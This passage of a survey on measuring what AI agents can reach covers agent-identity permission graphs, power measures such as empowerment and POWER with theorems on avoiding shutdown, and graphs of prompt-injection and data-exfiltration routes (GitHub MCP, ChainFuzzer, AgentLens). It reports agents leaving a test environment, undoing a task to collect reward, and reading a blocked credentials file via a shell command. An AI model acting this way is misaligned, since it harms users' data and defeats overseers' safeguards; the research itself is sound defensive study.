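Secrets left in files are harder to account for. Semperis, another identity-security vendor, warns that people often keep blueprint passwords in configuration files, scripts and code repositories. Anyone who finds one can log in as the blueprint or its agents. A directory records that the password exists, but not who can read the file containing it. BloodHound's collector for Entra agents sensibly does not read credentials, so it would not find the keys in the build log.

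Other links are missing because nobody has documented them. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes how someone with Entra's administrator role for managing agents could also take over identities unrelated to agents. According to ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national cybersecurity team, Silverfort reported the problem on 1 March 2026 and Microsoft had fixed it everywhere by 9 April. Until then, a graph based on the role's intended scope would have lacked a real route to full control. The way to find such links is to try them. Compass Security ran about 460 tests of which roles and permissions could change agent identities and blueprints, and 60 of the attempts succeeded.

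SpecterOps's extension adds an edge only when the collector can confirm the relationship. For now, it deliberately omits who shares a connection and much of what happens in Azure AI Foundry, another Microsoft platform for building agents. Shamir argues that a graph is useful only if its edges are reliable. But these omissions mean the graph can understate what an agent can reach, whereas NetSPA's pessimistic assumptions lead it to overstate what an attacker can reach.

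Even a complete permission graph would not show the build-log agent's leak, because the leak gives nobody a new permission. Researchers have therefore begun to draw separate graphs of how data moves through agents.

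## Power as a range of reachable outcomes in AI research, 2005 to 2026

Separately from the work on attack graphs, AI researchers have developed measures of how much influence an agent has over the future, whatever its goals are. In their papers, an agent may be a simulated animal, a robot or a program that moves around a small grid.

### Empowerment

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one quantity that would be useful to almost any creature in almost any situation. Sugar matters to a bacterium, rank to a chimpanzee and money to a person because each gives its owner more options. But the number of available actions is a poor measure of control, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results at different times.

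They therefore treat the agent's actions as a message and its later observations as the received signal. *Empowerment* is the channel capacity between the two, or the most information that the actions could carry to the observations:

𝔈ₙ = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ).

Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions, Sₜ₊ₙ is what the agent senses afterwards, and I is their mutual information, the average number of bits that one reveals about the other. Empowerment is the maximum of I over all possible ways of choosing the actions. An agent that can reliably produce any one of four different observations has two bits of empowerment.

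If every action has a definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can reach, so doubling that number adds one bit. If every action instead leads to one of the same four states at random, the agent can reach all four but has no influence over which one it gets, so its empowerment is zero.

Only effects that the agent can perceive count toward its empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues use the example of a neuron in your brain that you can cause to fire. A neurosurgeon may notice the neuron firing, but if you never perceive the effect, it adds nothing to your empowerment. This is a drawback for measuring harm, because an AI agent could post a secret on a page that it never reads, and the leak would not add to its empowerment.

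*Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, points out that the choice of actions that achieves the maximum in the empowerment calculation is not how an agent seeking empowerment would behave. Empowerment measures what the agent could do, so it is closer to permissions and affordances than to propensity.

### Relative reachability

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to train agents to complete tasks without needless damage, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. The agents learn by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error with numerical rewards. The method subtracts a penalty from the reward when an action makes other states harder or impossible to reach.

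They first define R(x; y), the reachability of state y from state x, as the highest expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps to y. If γ is less than 1, distant states count for less. If γ is 1, R is simply the best possible chance of ever reaching y. The penalty for being in state s instead of a baseline state s′ is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over every state y, and |S| is the number of states. In words, it is the average loss of reachability.

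In one test, a box blocks the agent's path. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere it can be moved back from. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, was at its maximum for both routes, so the agent took the shorter one. With relative reachability, it took the longer one.

The agent's behaviour also depended on the baseline, the state against which the researchers measured its effects. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, some versions of the agent rescued a vase from the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing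 for that one step prevented both behaviours.

Krakovna and colleagues explain why penalizing lost empowerment would not be enough. If the agent replaced the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, which would break at the end of the belt, it might have as many options as before and so receive no penalty for destroying the vase. Relative reachability also takes into account which states the agent can no longer reach.

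### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A goal here is a *reward function* R, which assigns a number to every state. They work out how well an agent could do from state s for each goal, then average over many possible goals:

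POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the total reward from the best possible course of action, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change where it already is. E is the average over goals. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent can go straight to any of n states and stay there. POWER is then n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one state, 0.67 for two and 0.9 for nine. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 reachable states raises POWER only from 0.9990 to 0.9995, whereas a simple count of states doubles.

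### The same three states under each measure

One of Turner and colleagues' examples has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can shut down permanently or enter a room on the left or right, which it can never leave. Each room has an entrance state and two others. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either of those two states or switch between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in the lower state but must leave the upper one after a single step.

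| State | Reachable states | Empowerment, one step | POWER, γ = 0.9 | Relative reachability penalty against the start, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| Lower state, left room | 2 | 1 bit | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Lower state, right room | 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Only POWER distinguishes the two rooms. For half of all goals, the better state in the left-hand room is the one where the agent can't stay. Relative reachability would penalise a transfer between the rooms equally in both directions, even though POWER rises in one direction and falls in the other. With the left-hand state as the baseline, the penalty for being in the right-hand state is 2/8, or 0.25, because the agent can no longer reach two states.

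Turner and colleagues admit that POWER can be misleading when the agent doesn't know what to do. You could pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win. In their example, an agent has an astronomical number of actions. One state leads easily to either of two outcomes. Another leads to three, but two each require one particular action that the agent has almost no chance of finding. With random rewards, POWER is 0.75 in the second state and 0.67 in the first. If the calculation uses the best plan the agent knows instead of the best possible plan, the second state's value falls to 0.5, below the first's. A privilege graph has the same problem when a step requires a password the agent hasn't guessed.

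### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues also proved theorems about which actions are best for most goals. They defined "most" by taking any goal and considering every possible way to shuffle its rewards among the states. If one state's options include a copy of another's, as the right-hand room's options include a copy of the left-hand room's, then the first state has more POWER in at least as many shufflings as the second does.

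By a related theorem, going right is optimal in at least as many shufflings as going left, provided the agent can reach each room only by choosing that room's direction. Another result is that, for most goals in the same sense, an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time does not end up in any one state picked in advance, including shutdown.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a numerical example using the same rooms. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down. If we swap the value of shutdown with that of a state in the right-hand room valued at 1, the agent will go right.

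The theorems assume that the number of states is finite, that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the agent always acts optimally. They also require the environment to have the right symmetry, and they count every shuffling equally. In one environment that Turner and colleagues constructed, the action leading to more POWER is optimal for only a third of goals, so the results aren't true by definition.

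### Doubts about trained systems

Turner and colleagues cautioned that agents often see only part of their environment, that trained systems rarely act optimally, and that the theorems do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They found the same tendency to seek power in many kinds of decision-making, provided that changing some setting, such as the goal, can redirect the choice from one outcome to another.

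Turner later became much more critical of the original work. In May 2023, he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post about the theorems, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. The theorems assume an agent tries to maximise its reward, but a system trained with rewards need not have that goal.

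Thorstad has three other objections. First, avoiding shutdown falls far short of seeking enough power to disempower humanity, and an agent might want a stronger position for a benign purpose, such as saving whales. Second, designers could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where the agent only counts sheep. By the theorems' logic, most goals would then favour entering Dreamland and staying there. If that seems absurd because the states are so similar, then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent will choose. Third, knowing how an agent would act if someone shuffled its values reveals little about how it will act with the values it has.

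Most of these objections are about propensity, so POWER could still fairly describe what a position allows. Dreamland is also a problem for the measurement, because its sheep-counting states would raise POWER, empowerment and the number of reachable states. An AI agent that can write any text to a private scratch file can reach a vast number of states, nearly all of them trivial.

Some pairs of situations may also be impossible to rank by power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines four ways of comparing power and finds that each leaves many pairs unranked, much like the weakest-adversary comparison for networks.

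### Estimates for language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adapted empowerment to agents that read and write text. Its measure, *effective empowerment*, is the mutual information between an agent's action and a later state, averaged over the states the agent visits. It uses the agent's actual behaviour instead of the best possible choice of actions. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that information measured this way can't exceed true empowerment, which depends on the state, the environment and the available actions. An agent that always took the same action in a given state would score zero however much access it had, so Song and colleagues give agents many different goals to vary their behaviour.

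The estimator EELMA learns from records of what agents saw and did. It converts the text into lists of numbers and trains neural networks to tell the observation that actually came later from ones taken at random from other runs. The networks do this once with the agent's action as an input and once without it. The estimate is how much including the action improves their performance.

The researchers first tested EELMA on two games where they could directly calculate what it estimates: a five-by-five grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the calculated values was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The researchers then reworded the descriptions of each state. Direct counting treated each wording as a new state, so it was off by 0.30 bits in the grid and 0.44 in the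 puzzle, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for EELMA.

When the prompt's instructions to reason step by step before acting were removed, the agent's effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. The rules and available moves had not changed, so the difference came entirely from the agent. A reachable set built from permissions would have been the same with or without the instructions.

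The next tests used WebArena, a set of imitation websites, and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. All are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. On three of the four sites, empowerment closely followed task performance, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the shopping site there was no clear relationship, perhaps because the difficulty was in reasoning about prices. Across all the WebArena results combined, the correlation was only 0.39, although simpler measures of variety in the agents' behaviour did worse, at 0.16 or less.

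Qwen scored surprisingly high on the imitation Reddit site despite doing badly at its tasks. In 40% of its runs, it left the test environment for outside websites, including the real Reddit. Song and colleagues consider its score inflated, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure skill, but these exits would be the test's most important result for anyone measuring reach.

On τ-bench, a customer-service test with tools, EELMA's scores for three sizes of Qwen2.5 rose with model size on airline tasks, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74. On retail tasks the order reversed. The smaller models invented invalid tool calls, which produced many different error messages, and EELMA counted these as influence.

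The experiment most relevant to security removed the automatic login from a shopping site's administration pages, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, managed this in 137 of 182 runs. EELMA's score averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so these numbers are only approximate. Still, the score rose when the agent gained new access, although EELMA was given no information that logging in mattered. The difference between valid and invalid entries was significant for passwords but not for usernames, which are of little use alone.

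*Active Inference* (2026) separates objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. An agent that doesn't know what one of its tools can do may have much more objective than subjective empowerment. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates empowerment from stored records of past behaviour, though not specifically for language models.

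Other researchers measure the power of people affected by an AI system. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a person who can choose among k goals and be sure of achieving any of them has log₂ k bits of power. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calculates a person's empowerment over a whole sequence of states. This addresses a fault that Turner and colleagues had found in the original empowerment measure, which depends only on the final observation and so misses control over what happens before it.

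### Weights and models

A basic attack graph shows whether an outcome is reachable, and most scores on attack graphs describe the routes to a goal that an analyst has already chosen. The AI measures cover many outcomes at once and account for how reliably the agent can bring them about. They can also weight some outcomes more than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding a weight for each state to their formula and learning the weights from human feedback. In POWER, the weighting comes from the choice of goals to average over. That choice can decide the result, and Turner and colleagues show that a suitable choice gives even the shutdown state the highest possible POWER.

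To calculate any of the three measures exactly, an analyst needs a model of the environment that gives the probability of each result of each action. Permission records list what an agent may do, but not, for example, how often a colleague will act on a message from the agent. The calculation can also be too large. Krakovna and colleagues compute reachability between every pair of states, which they say is impractical for anything more complex than small grids. Sheyner's larger test network had four machines and 6,190 reachable states, which makes about 38 million pairs.

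EELMA needs no such model, but it can learn only from recorded runs. If nobody had shown the build-log agent a hidden request during those runs, the records would contain no leak, and the estimate would leave out that reachable outcome.

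## Graphs of agents, tools and data flows, 2025 to 2026

The build-log agent's leak can appear in a graph before it happens if the graph records how data could move between the agent's tools. Researchers and security companies have drawn several such graphs since mid-2025. They chose very different nodes and edges, and only some tested their paths on running agents.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warned against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can then use prompt injection to make the agent fetch the private data and send it out. A tool that reads and sends email provides all three, since anyone can write to the mailbox.

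Willison thinks the only safe course is to remove one of the three. He distrusts filters said to stop 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording the instructions until one version works. The outward channel is usually the easiest to remove. Willison approves of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI was rolling out in June 2026, because it limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Hidden instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers.

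Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, had already used the phrase in May 2025 to describe an attack that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs demonstrated. GitHub hosts developers' code in public and private projects, and its official MCP server lets an agent read and change those projects. The attacker files an issue on a public project and includes instructions for an agent. When the owner's agent reads the issue, it searches the owner's private projects and puts information from them into a proposed change to the public one. According to Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), this was among the first weaknesses the company's automated scanner found.

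As with the build-log agent, the software worked as designed. Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the attack exploited no bug in the server and the agent could read the private projects because it used the owner's account. In DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, Milanta and Beurer-Kellner call the problem architectural. Users could avoid it by checking every action before approving it, but the researchers suspect that many choose "always allow".

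In August 2025, GitHub began scanning for credentials in tool calls that involve public projects (GitHub, 2025). Such a filter could stop the keys in the build log from reaching a public page, but not private text that doesn't look like a credential.

### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs (2025) published the method behind its scanner in July 2025 under the name *toxic flow analysis*. Snyk had bought the company a month earlier, according to Snyk's *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025).

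The program builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent might use its tools. It labels each tool by how far its content can be trusted, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out. It then searches for sequences that would breach security, such as reading untrusted text, fetching private data, and then using a tool that can send that data out. It scores each one and warns the user. The analysis can use records of the agent's activity as well as its configuration.

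Labels make the search manageable. An agent with 30 tools has 2³⁰ possible tool combinations, more than a billion. But if ten tools fall under each of the three labels, there are only 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ways to pick one tool from each label.

The result depends on correct labels, and ways to send data out are especially easy to overlook. Any tool that makes a web request, even to load an image, can send information out in the address it requests. Willison has collected examples. Abi Raghuram showed that an agent in the note-taking product Notion could send out client data in its web-search queries, although the search tool appears only to bring information in. Anthropic had restricted the web-fetching tool in its Claude chatbot to addresses from the user, from search results or from pages already fetched. Ayush Paul then showed that the agent's choice of which links to follow could carry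 private information to a website's owner. Anthropic has since closed that route.

Inputs that don't come through tools need labels too. The build-log agent has two tools, but the untrusted text arrives with the developer's question. A program that labelled only the tools would find the private data and the public page but miss the untrusted text.

Snyk's scanner, which covers skills as well as MCP servers, now checks for toxic flows. It works from the tools' names and descriptions, so a misleading description could produce a wrong label.

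The GitHub case shows that the method can find a real weakness, but neither company published error rates with the July announcement. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), an entry in a consultancy's guide to new technology, calls the technique promising but still in its early stages. False alarms could be a problem, because many useful agents have all three properties. For an email assistant, the warning would be correct but wouldn't help the operator decide what to change.

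### Agents as facts in MulVAL

Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, extended MulVAL, the tool that derives what an attacker could obtain from facts and if-then rules. Their version, published in June 2025, is for applications in which several agents pass work to one another. An analyst describes such an application with these facts:

| Fact | What it records |
|---|---|
| inputAgent | The agent receives the user's request |
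| outputAgent | The agent produces the final result, which is either text or an action |
| execCode | The agent can use a particular tool |
| hacl | One agent communicates directly with another, through short-term memory, long-term memory or by passing on its output |
| dataFlow | One agent's data reaches another indirectly, through a shared resource |
| externalInteraction | The agent exchanges data with an outside service, such as a website or mail server |
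| llmEngine | The agent runs on a particular language model |
| vulExists | That model has a known flaw, with a given technique, impact and severity |
| missingGuardrail | The agent lacks a particular safeguard, such as a filter on its input |

The flaws come from a database that the researchers built because no standard catalogue of flaws in language models existed. Each record lists the attack, the model version it worked on, the kind of tool and permissions involved and, where known, its success rate.

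Nine rules describe how an attack moves from one agent to the next. Three of them lead to false information in the final result, and six lead to a data leak. In simplified form, the first rule is

injectable(a) ← input(a) and model(a, m) and flaw(m) and unfiltered(a).

Agent a is vulnerable to prompt injection if it receives the user's request, runs on a model m with a flaw that allows such an attack, and has no input filter.

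The first test application plans trips. One agent extracts the destination, dates and interests from the user's request, a second researches the city online, and a third writes the itinerary. ATAG derives this chain:

| | New fact | What it follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The city agent is open to prompt injection | It receives the user's request, runs on GPT-4o-mini and has no input filter, and the database lists a suitable flaw in that model |
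| 2 | The research agent can act beyond its task | Fact 1, the link from the city agent, the research agent's internet access, and a second listed flaw in its model |
| 3 | The itinerary agent can give the traveller false information | Fact 2, the link from the research agent, the itinerary agent's role in producing the final result, and a third listed flaw in its model |

The complete graph has 18 nodes: 12 starting facts, three uses of a rule and three new facts. In the researchers' demonstration, an attacker alters the user's request by adding an instruction to favour a certain website. The city agent passes the instruction on, the research agent reads hidden text on the site, and the traveller's itinerary includes a place the attacker chose.

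If the developers add an input filter to the city agent, one starting fact disappears from the graph, and so do all three conclusions. But the research agent would still read web pages, and a page it found by itself could contain the same hidden text. The second rule cannot represent this because it requires the previous agent to be open to injection. Gandhi and colleagues say that users can add rules for more scenarios, but the graph will omit this route until someone adds a rule for it.

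The rules also don't use the fact listing an agent's tools. They distinguish agents by their links, models, safeguards and outside connections. Giving the research agent a hotel-booking tool would not change the graph unless somebody also wrote a rule about bookings.

#### Paths and scores

To list attack paths, ATAG starts with each rule that needs only starting facts and extends the path one step at a time. If a result can feed several rules, the program copies the path and follows each branch until no more rules apply. The number of paths can therefore grow very quickly, and this kind of growth made the early version of MulVAL fail on a network of 20 machines. The search also does not check for loops. The nine published rules cannot form one, but rules that users add might.

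ATAG calculates two kinds of risk score. For a single agent, the score is

number of links to other agents × success rate of attacks on its model.

The number of links is a rough measure of the damage a compromised agent could do. An agent that controls a company's payments but communicates with only one other agent would score lower than a harmless agent with ten links.

To score a path, ATAG multiplies each rule's score by the scores of all the conditions the rule needs. If several rules lead to the same fact, it uses the highest score. With no other adjustments, a path of three steps that each succeed 60% of the time would score 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. This assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful here because all three trip-planning agents run on the same model. Because only the highest score counts, a second route to the same outcome raises the risk only if it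 scores higher than the first. In the formulas of Wang and colleagues, even a harder second route adds to the risk. The two case studies report no scores, so they provide nothing to compare with the results of real attacks.

#### The evidence for ATAG

The second application answers email. A coordinating agent assigns work to four others, which fetch, sort and rank messages and write replies. An outsider's first email gets the system to reveal its own instructions, and a second gets it to reply with extracts from private messages. ATAG's graph includes both outcomes, but its rule for the data leak requires the agent to be vulnerable to the first attack too. An attacker who guessed how the system worked might not need the first attack.

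The same team devised the attacks and wrote the rules, so these cases show that MulVAL can represent attacks on agents but do not test whether ATAG can find an attack the team had not thought of. Both applications run on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Gandhi and colleagues left larger applications to future work. The database has 44 records on 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the researchers' own attacks. That is little more than one record per version, so the lack of a record is weak evidence that a model is safe.

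### Testing the paths

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 open-source applications and found that most of the confirmed vulnerabilities involved more than one tool. In its graph, each node is a tool. An edge connects two tools if the second can use the first's output as input, or if the first can write to a file or database that the second reads or runs.

ChainFuzzer traces chains of tools backwards from *sinks*, which are tools that pass their input to a risky operation, such as running a command or querying a database. Of the 998 tools, 199 were sinks. A language model then discarded chains that would make no sense in a realistic task, leaving 2,388 chains, or about 119 per application. The applications had about 50 tools each, and sampled chains averaged between four and five tools. Trying every sequence would have been impractical, because 50 tools can form about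 254 million sequences of five different tools.

The researchers checked 200 of the chains against the code. Of the 740 edges in those chains, 714 were real (96%), and 183 chains were correct throughout (92%). They did not count the real edges that ChainFuzzer missed. An attacker could still use an odd chain that the language model threw out.

ChainFuzzer then had to make the agents follow the chains. Prompts written straight from a chain succeeded in only 27% of runs. Comparing what the agent did with the intended chain, revising the prompt and trying again raised the rate to 95%. Someone who tries each path once will therefore greatly underestimate what an agent can reach.

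Finally, ChainFuzzer sent harmful input along each working chain to see whether the input took effect. If the model refused, ChainFuzzer altered the input and repeated the test. In a sample of 100 confirmed vulnerabilities, the original input worked in 18% of trials and altered versions in 89%.

ChainFuzzer found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications. On average, each application took 3.4 hours and used six million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). In 225 cases the harmful input came from the user, which matters for a service open to strangers but much less for an agent that runs on its user's own computer. ChainFuzzer also confirms a command-injection vulnerability whenever the test input reaches the function that runs commands, which some operators would consider normal behaviour for a tool designed to run them.

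#### Paths through an agent's code

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed graph. Its nodes are parts of an agent's program, such as functions, tools, memory and connections to the language model. An edge means that one part calls another, sends it data or controls whether it runs. AGENTLENS marks known and suspected weaknesses on the nodes and records what each safeguard checks, whereas ATAG records only that a safeguard is missing.

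AgentLens searches for paths that connect places where outside content can enter to risky operations. It removes duplicate paths and ranks the rest, giving priority to severe weaknesses and short paths. A language model then writes a test conversation of up to five turns for each path, and AgentLens runs it on the real agent with all its safeguards in place. Human experts reviewed the findings.

In five widely used coding agents, the researchers found 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, 12 of which now have identifiers in the public catalogue of software flaws. Auditing each agent took about 40 minutes. The number of weaknesses in an agent did not reliably predict the number of paths. Goose had 303 nodes with a weakness and 12 paths, while Aider had 60 such nodes and 19 paths.

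One vulnerability in Aider lets an attacker use a web address in a project's documentation to make Aider send requests to internal systems that outsiders cannot reach. Aider asks the user to confirm before it fetches a page, but neither the function that finds the address nor the one that fetches the page checks whether the address points to an internal system.

The researchers also tested AgentLens on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, using 20 publicly known vulnerabilities. It found 15 of them and raised no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that AgentLens uses, found at most two in each of three attempts by itself, so AgentLens's result is unlikely to come from answers memorized in training, although Lv and colleagues do not rule this out. This test is the best evidence so far that drawing a graph helps to find real attacks on agents. No complete list of vulnerabilities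 exists for the five coding agents, so nobody knows how many AgentLens missed. Results may also differ for agents that do other kinds of work.

AgentLens, which runs the agent to test it, found 11 vulnerabilities in Langflow, a program for building agents. AgentFuzz also runs the agent but tests only one prompt at a time, and it found three. Agent Audit, which reads the code without running it, found none that the researchers could confirm, and its warnings included dummy passwords in test files.

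#### Reconstructing an attack

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Agent-BOM, a graph meant to explain attacks after they happen. The graph is named after a bill of materials, the list of parts that go into a product, and has two layers. One contains the lasting parts of an agent, such as its model, prompts, tools and long-term memory. The other contains what happened in a particular run: the outside input, the agent's goal, reasoning, decisions and actions, and the results of those actions. Edges connect parts to the parts they depend on, each event to the next, events to the tools or memory they used, and agents to other agents.

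A rule for finding attacks has four parts:

⟨starting point, search backwards, search forwards, conditions⟩.

An investigator might start from a suspicious tool call, trace back to the source of its input and forward to its effects, then check whether the source was trustworthy and whether the user had approved the action.

In one test, an agent stores a harmful command in its long-term memory as if it were the user's preference. In a later session it retrieves the command and deletes its own workspace. Agent-BOM connects the two sessions with an edge through the memory. A graph of what an agent could reach needs the same kind of edge, because text that enters in one session can trigger a tool call weeks later.

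Li and colleagues staged four attacks on OpenClaw, which ran on GPT-5, and covered ten categories of risk from the security organisation OWASP. They reconstructed all four attacks with Agent-BOM, which shows the route an agent took but not the other routes open to it. They gave no running costs and reported no tests on runs without an attack, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. The method also depends on detailed records, and the researchers expect long-term memory and groups of agents to be the hardest cases in practice.

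The table compares the four graphs. Readers cannot rank the methods by their number of findings, because the researchers tested different systems and counted different things.

| | Nodes | Edges | Tested on | Confirmed findings | False alarms | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAG | Facts and uses of rules | Which facts a rule needs or produces | Two applications | Two staged attacks | Not measured | Not reported |
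| ChainFuzzer | Tools | Data passing between tools | 20 applications | 365 vulnerabilities | 26 of 740 edges checked | 3.4 hours and 6 million tokens per application |
| Agent-BOM | Parts of an agent and events in a run | Dependencies, sequence, use of tools and memory, messages | One assistant | Four staged attacks | Not measured | Not reported |
| AgentLens | Parts of a program | Calls, data and control | Five coding agents | 44 vulnerabilities | None in a separate test on OpenClaw | 40 minutes per agent |

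### Why agents are harder to map than networks

An edge in an agent graph may depend on whether a model treats a piece of text as an instruction, and the same model may do so in one run but not in the next, whereas a firewall either allows a connection or blocks it. An analyst therefore has to decide whether to keep an edge that almost never works.

Willison describes tests from July 2026 that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in the coding tool Claude Code, where software decided which of the agent's actions to block. Even if every attempt were independent, this result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and the uncertainty is greater because the attempts came from only 72 scenarios. Willison would like more independent confirmation. He doubts that any such system could stop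 an attack in which a project's ordinary-looking setup instructions tell the agent to install a harmful package. Deleting the prompt-injection edge from the graph on this evidence would be premature, but giving it the same weight as for GPT-4o-mini would be misleading.

Human approval is also an unreliable barrier. In a study Anthropic published with those results, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous permission request during a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. The automatic system would have blocked 89% of these actions. An attack graph that omits every edge requiring a user's approval would therefore miss many routes that are open in practice.

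Tools can also change while an agent is in use. An MCP server provides its own list of tools, so Snyk's scanner has to connect to each server to read it. For servers on the user's machine, this means running the commands in the configuration file, and Snyk recommends doing so in an isolated environment if the source is untrusted. The scanner can repeat its checks at regular intervals, but the graph may be out of date between scans. Network administrators have the same problem with new machines and software, though their networks don't usually contain a component that chooses a new sequence of operations for every request.

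A general tool for running code poses a different problem because it can do the work of many other tools. Willison describes an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, in which the agent's file-reading tools refused to open a protected file of credentials, so the agent worked out that it could read the file with a command. In a graph with one node per tool, blocking the file reader would appear to close the route to the file. The command tool may also be able to fetch web pages and send data, in which case it completes the lethal trifecta by itself.

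An accurate graph would have to replace that one node with everything the agent's account can do on the computer and the network around it. ChainFuzzer and AgentLens avoid this by ending a path once an attacker can run code. That is enough to prove a vulnerability, but it leaves out what the attacker could reach next. A permission graph such as BloodHound's, which now includes Entra agents, could continue from there, but none of these papers combines the two kinds of graph.

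ATAG's flaw records also go out of date with each new model, because each record applies to a particular version of a model, just as a software flaw record normally applies to a particular version of a program. All nine of ATAG's rules require a recorded flaw in the agent's model. So if the developers of the trip planner switched to a newer model with no records, every attack path would disappear from the graph, even if the new model was no safer.

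Recorded success rates are no more durable. ChainFuzzer's rate rose from 18% to 89% when it altered its inputs, so a recorded rate partly reflects how hard the testers tried. The rate may also change when developers give the same model different instructions or tools. AgentLens is less affected because it attaches weaknesses to the agent's code. Developers who change the model can keep most of the graph, but they still have to rerun the tests.

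## Formal measures of an agent's authority, 2026

Permissions stay the same when developers switch to a new model, so a measure based on permissions alone doesn't go out of date as quickly as ATAG's flaw records. Two papers from the summer of 2026 propose such measures for groups of agents. Parisel looks for authority that builds up when agents can influence one another. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) proves that authority cannot grow as it passes from one agent to the next if the surrounding software enforces certain rules. Neither measure needs the model of the environment that empowerment and POWER require.

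Both papers use the term *blast radius*, but in Parisel's it means a distance between two actions, and in Muruaga's it means the set of resources an agent can still use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines it as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before a new authorisation decision is required. That definition also differs from Datadog's for Entra blueprints.

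### Distance in a resource tree

Parisel proposes *least autonomy* as a complement to least privilege. A least-privilege review covers what an identity can access. Parisel also considers what becomes possible when an agent's permissions combine with those of agents it can influence. For example, an agent that cannot open a file may still be able to approve someone else's access to it.

The calculation starts from a tree of the organisation's resources. The whole organisation is at the top, divisions and departments are below it, and individual resources are at the bottom. For any two resources, the analyst finds the smallest unit that contains both and notes its depth D, counting the top as zero. The basic distance between the resources is

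2^−(2D + 1).

This is 1/2 if only the whole organisation contains both, 1/8 if they share a division, and 1/32 if they share a department.

Each resource also has a label. It records whether the resource involves approving access or using it, and whether confidentiality, integrity or both are at stake. Resources inherit the labels of the units above them. There are nine possible labels, each with a multiplier F between 1 and 2. The *compositional blast radius* of actions a and b is

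d(a, b) = max(F(a), F(b)) × 2^−(2D + 1).

Each level of the tree changes the distance by a factor of four, and the labels change it by a factor of at most two, so the tree always outweighs the labels. Two trivial resources in different divisions are at least 0.5 apart, while the two most sensitive resources in one division are at most 0.25 apart. The measure therefore depends on the organisation chart being a good guide to which combinations are dangerous. It also doesn't account for what an action does, so reading and deleting the same file are at distance zero. Parisel leaves a scale of severity to future work.

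### Who can influence whom

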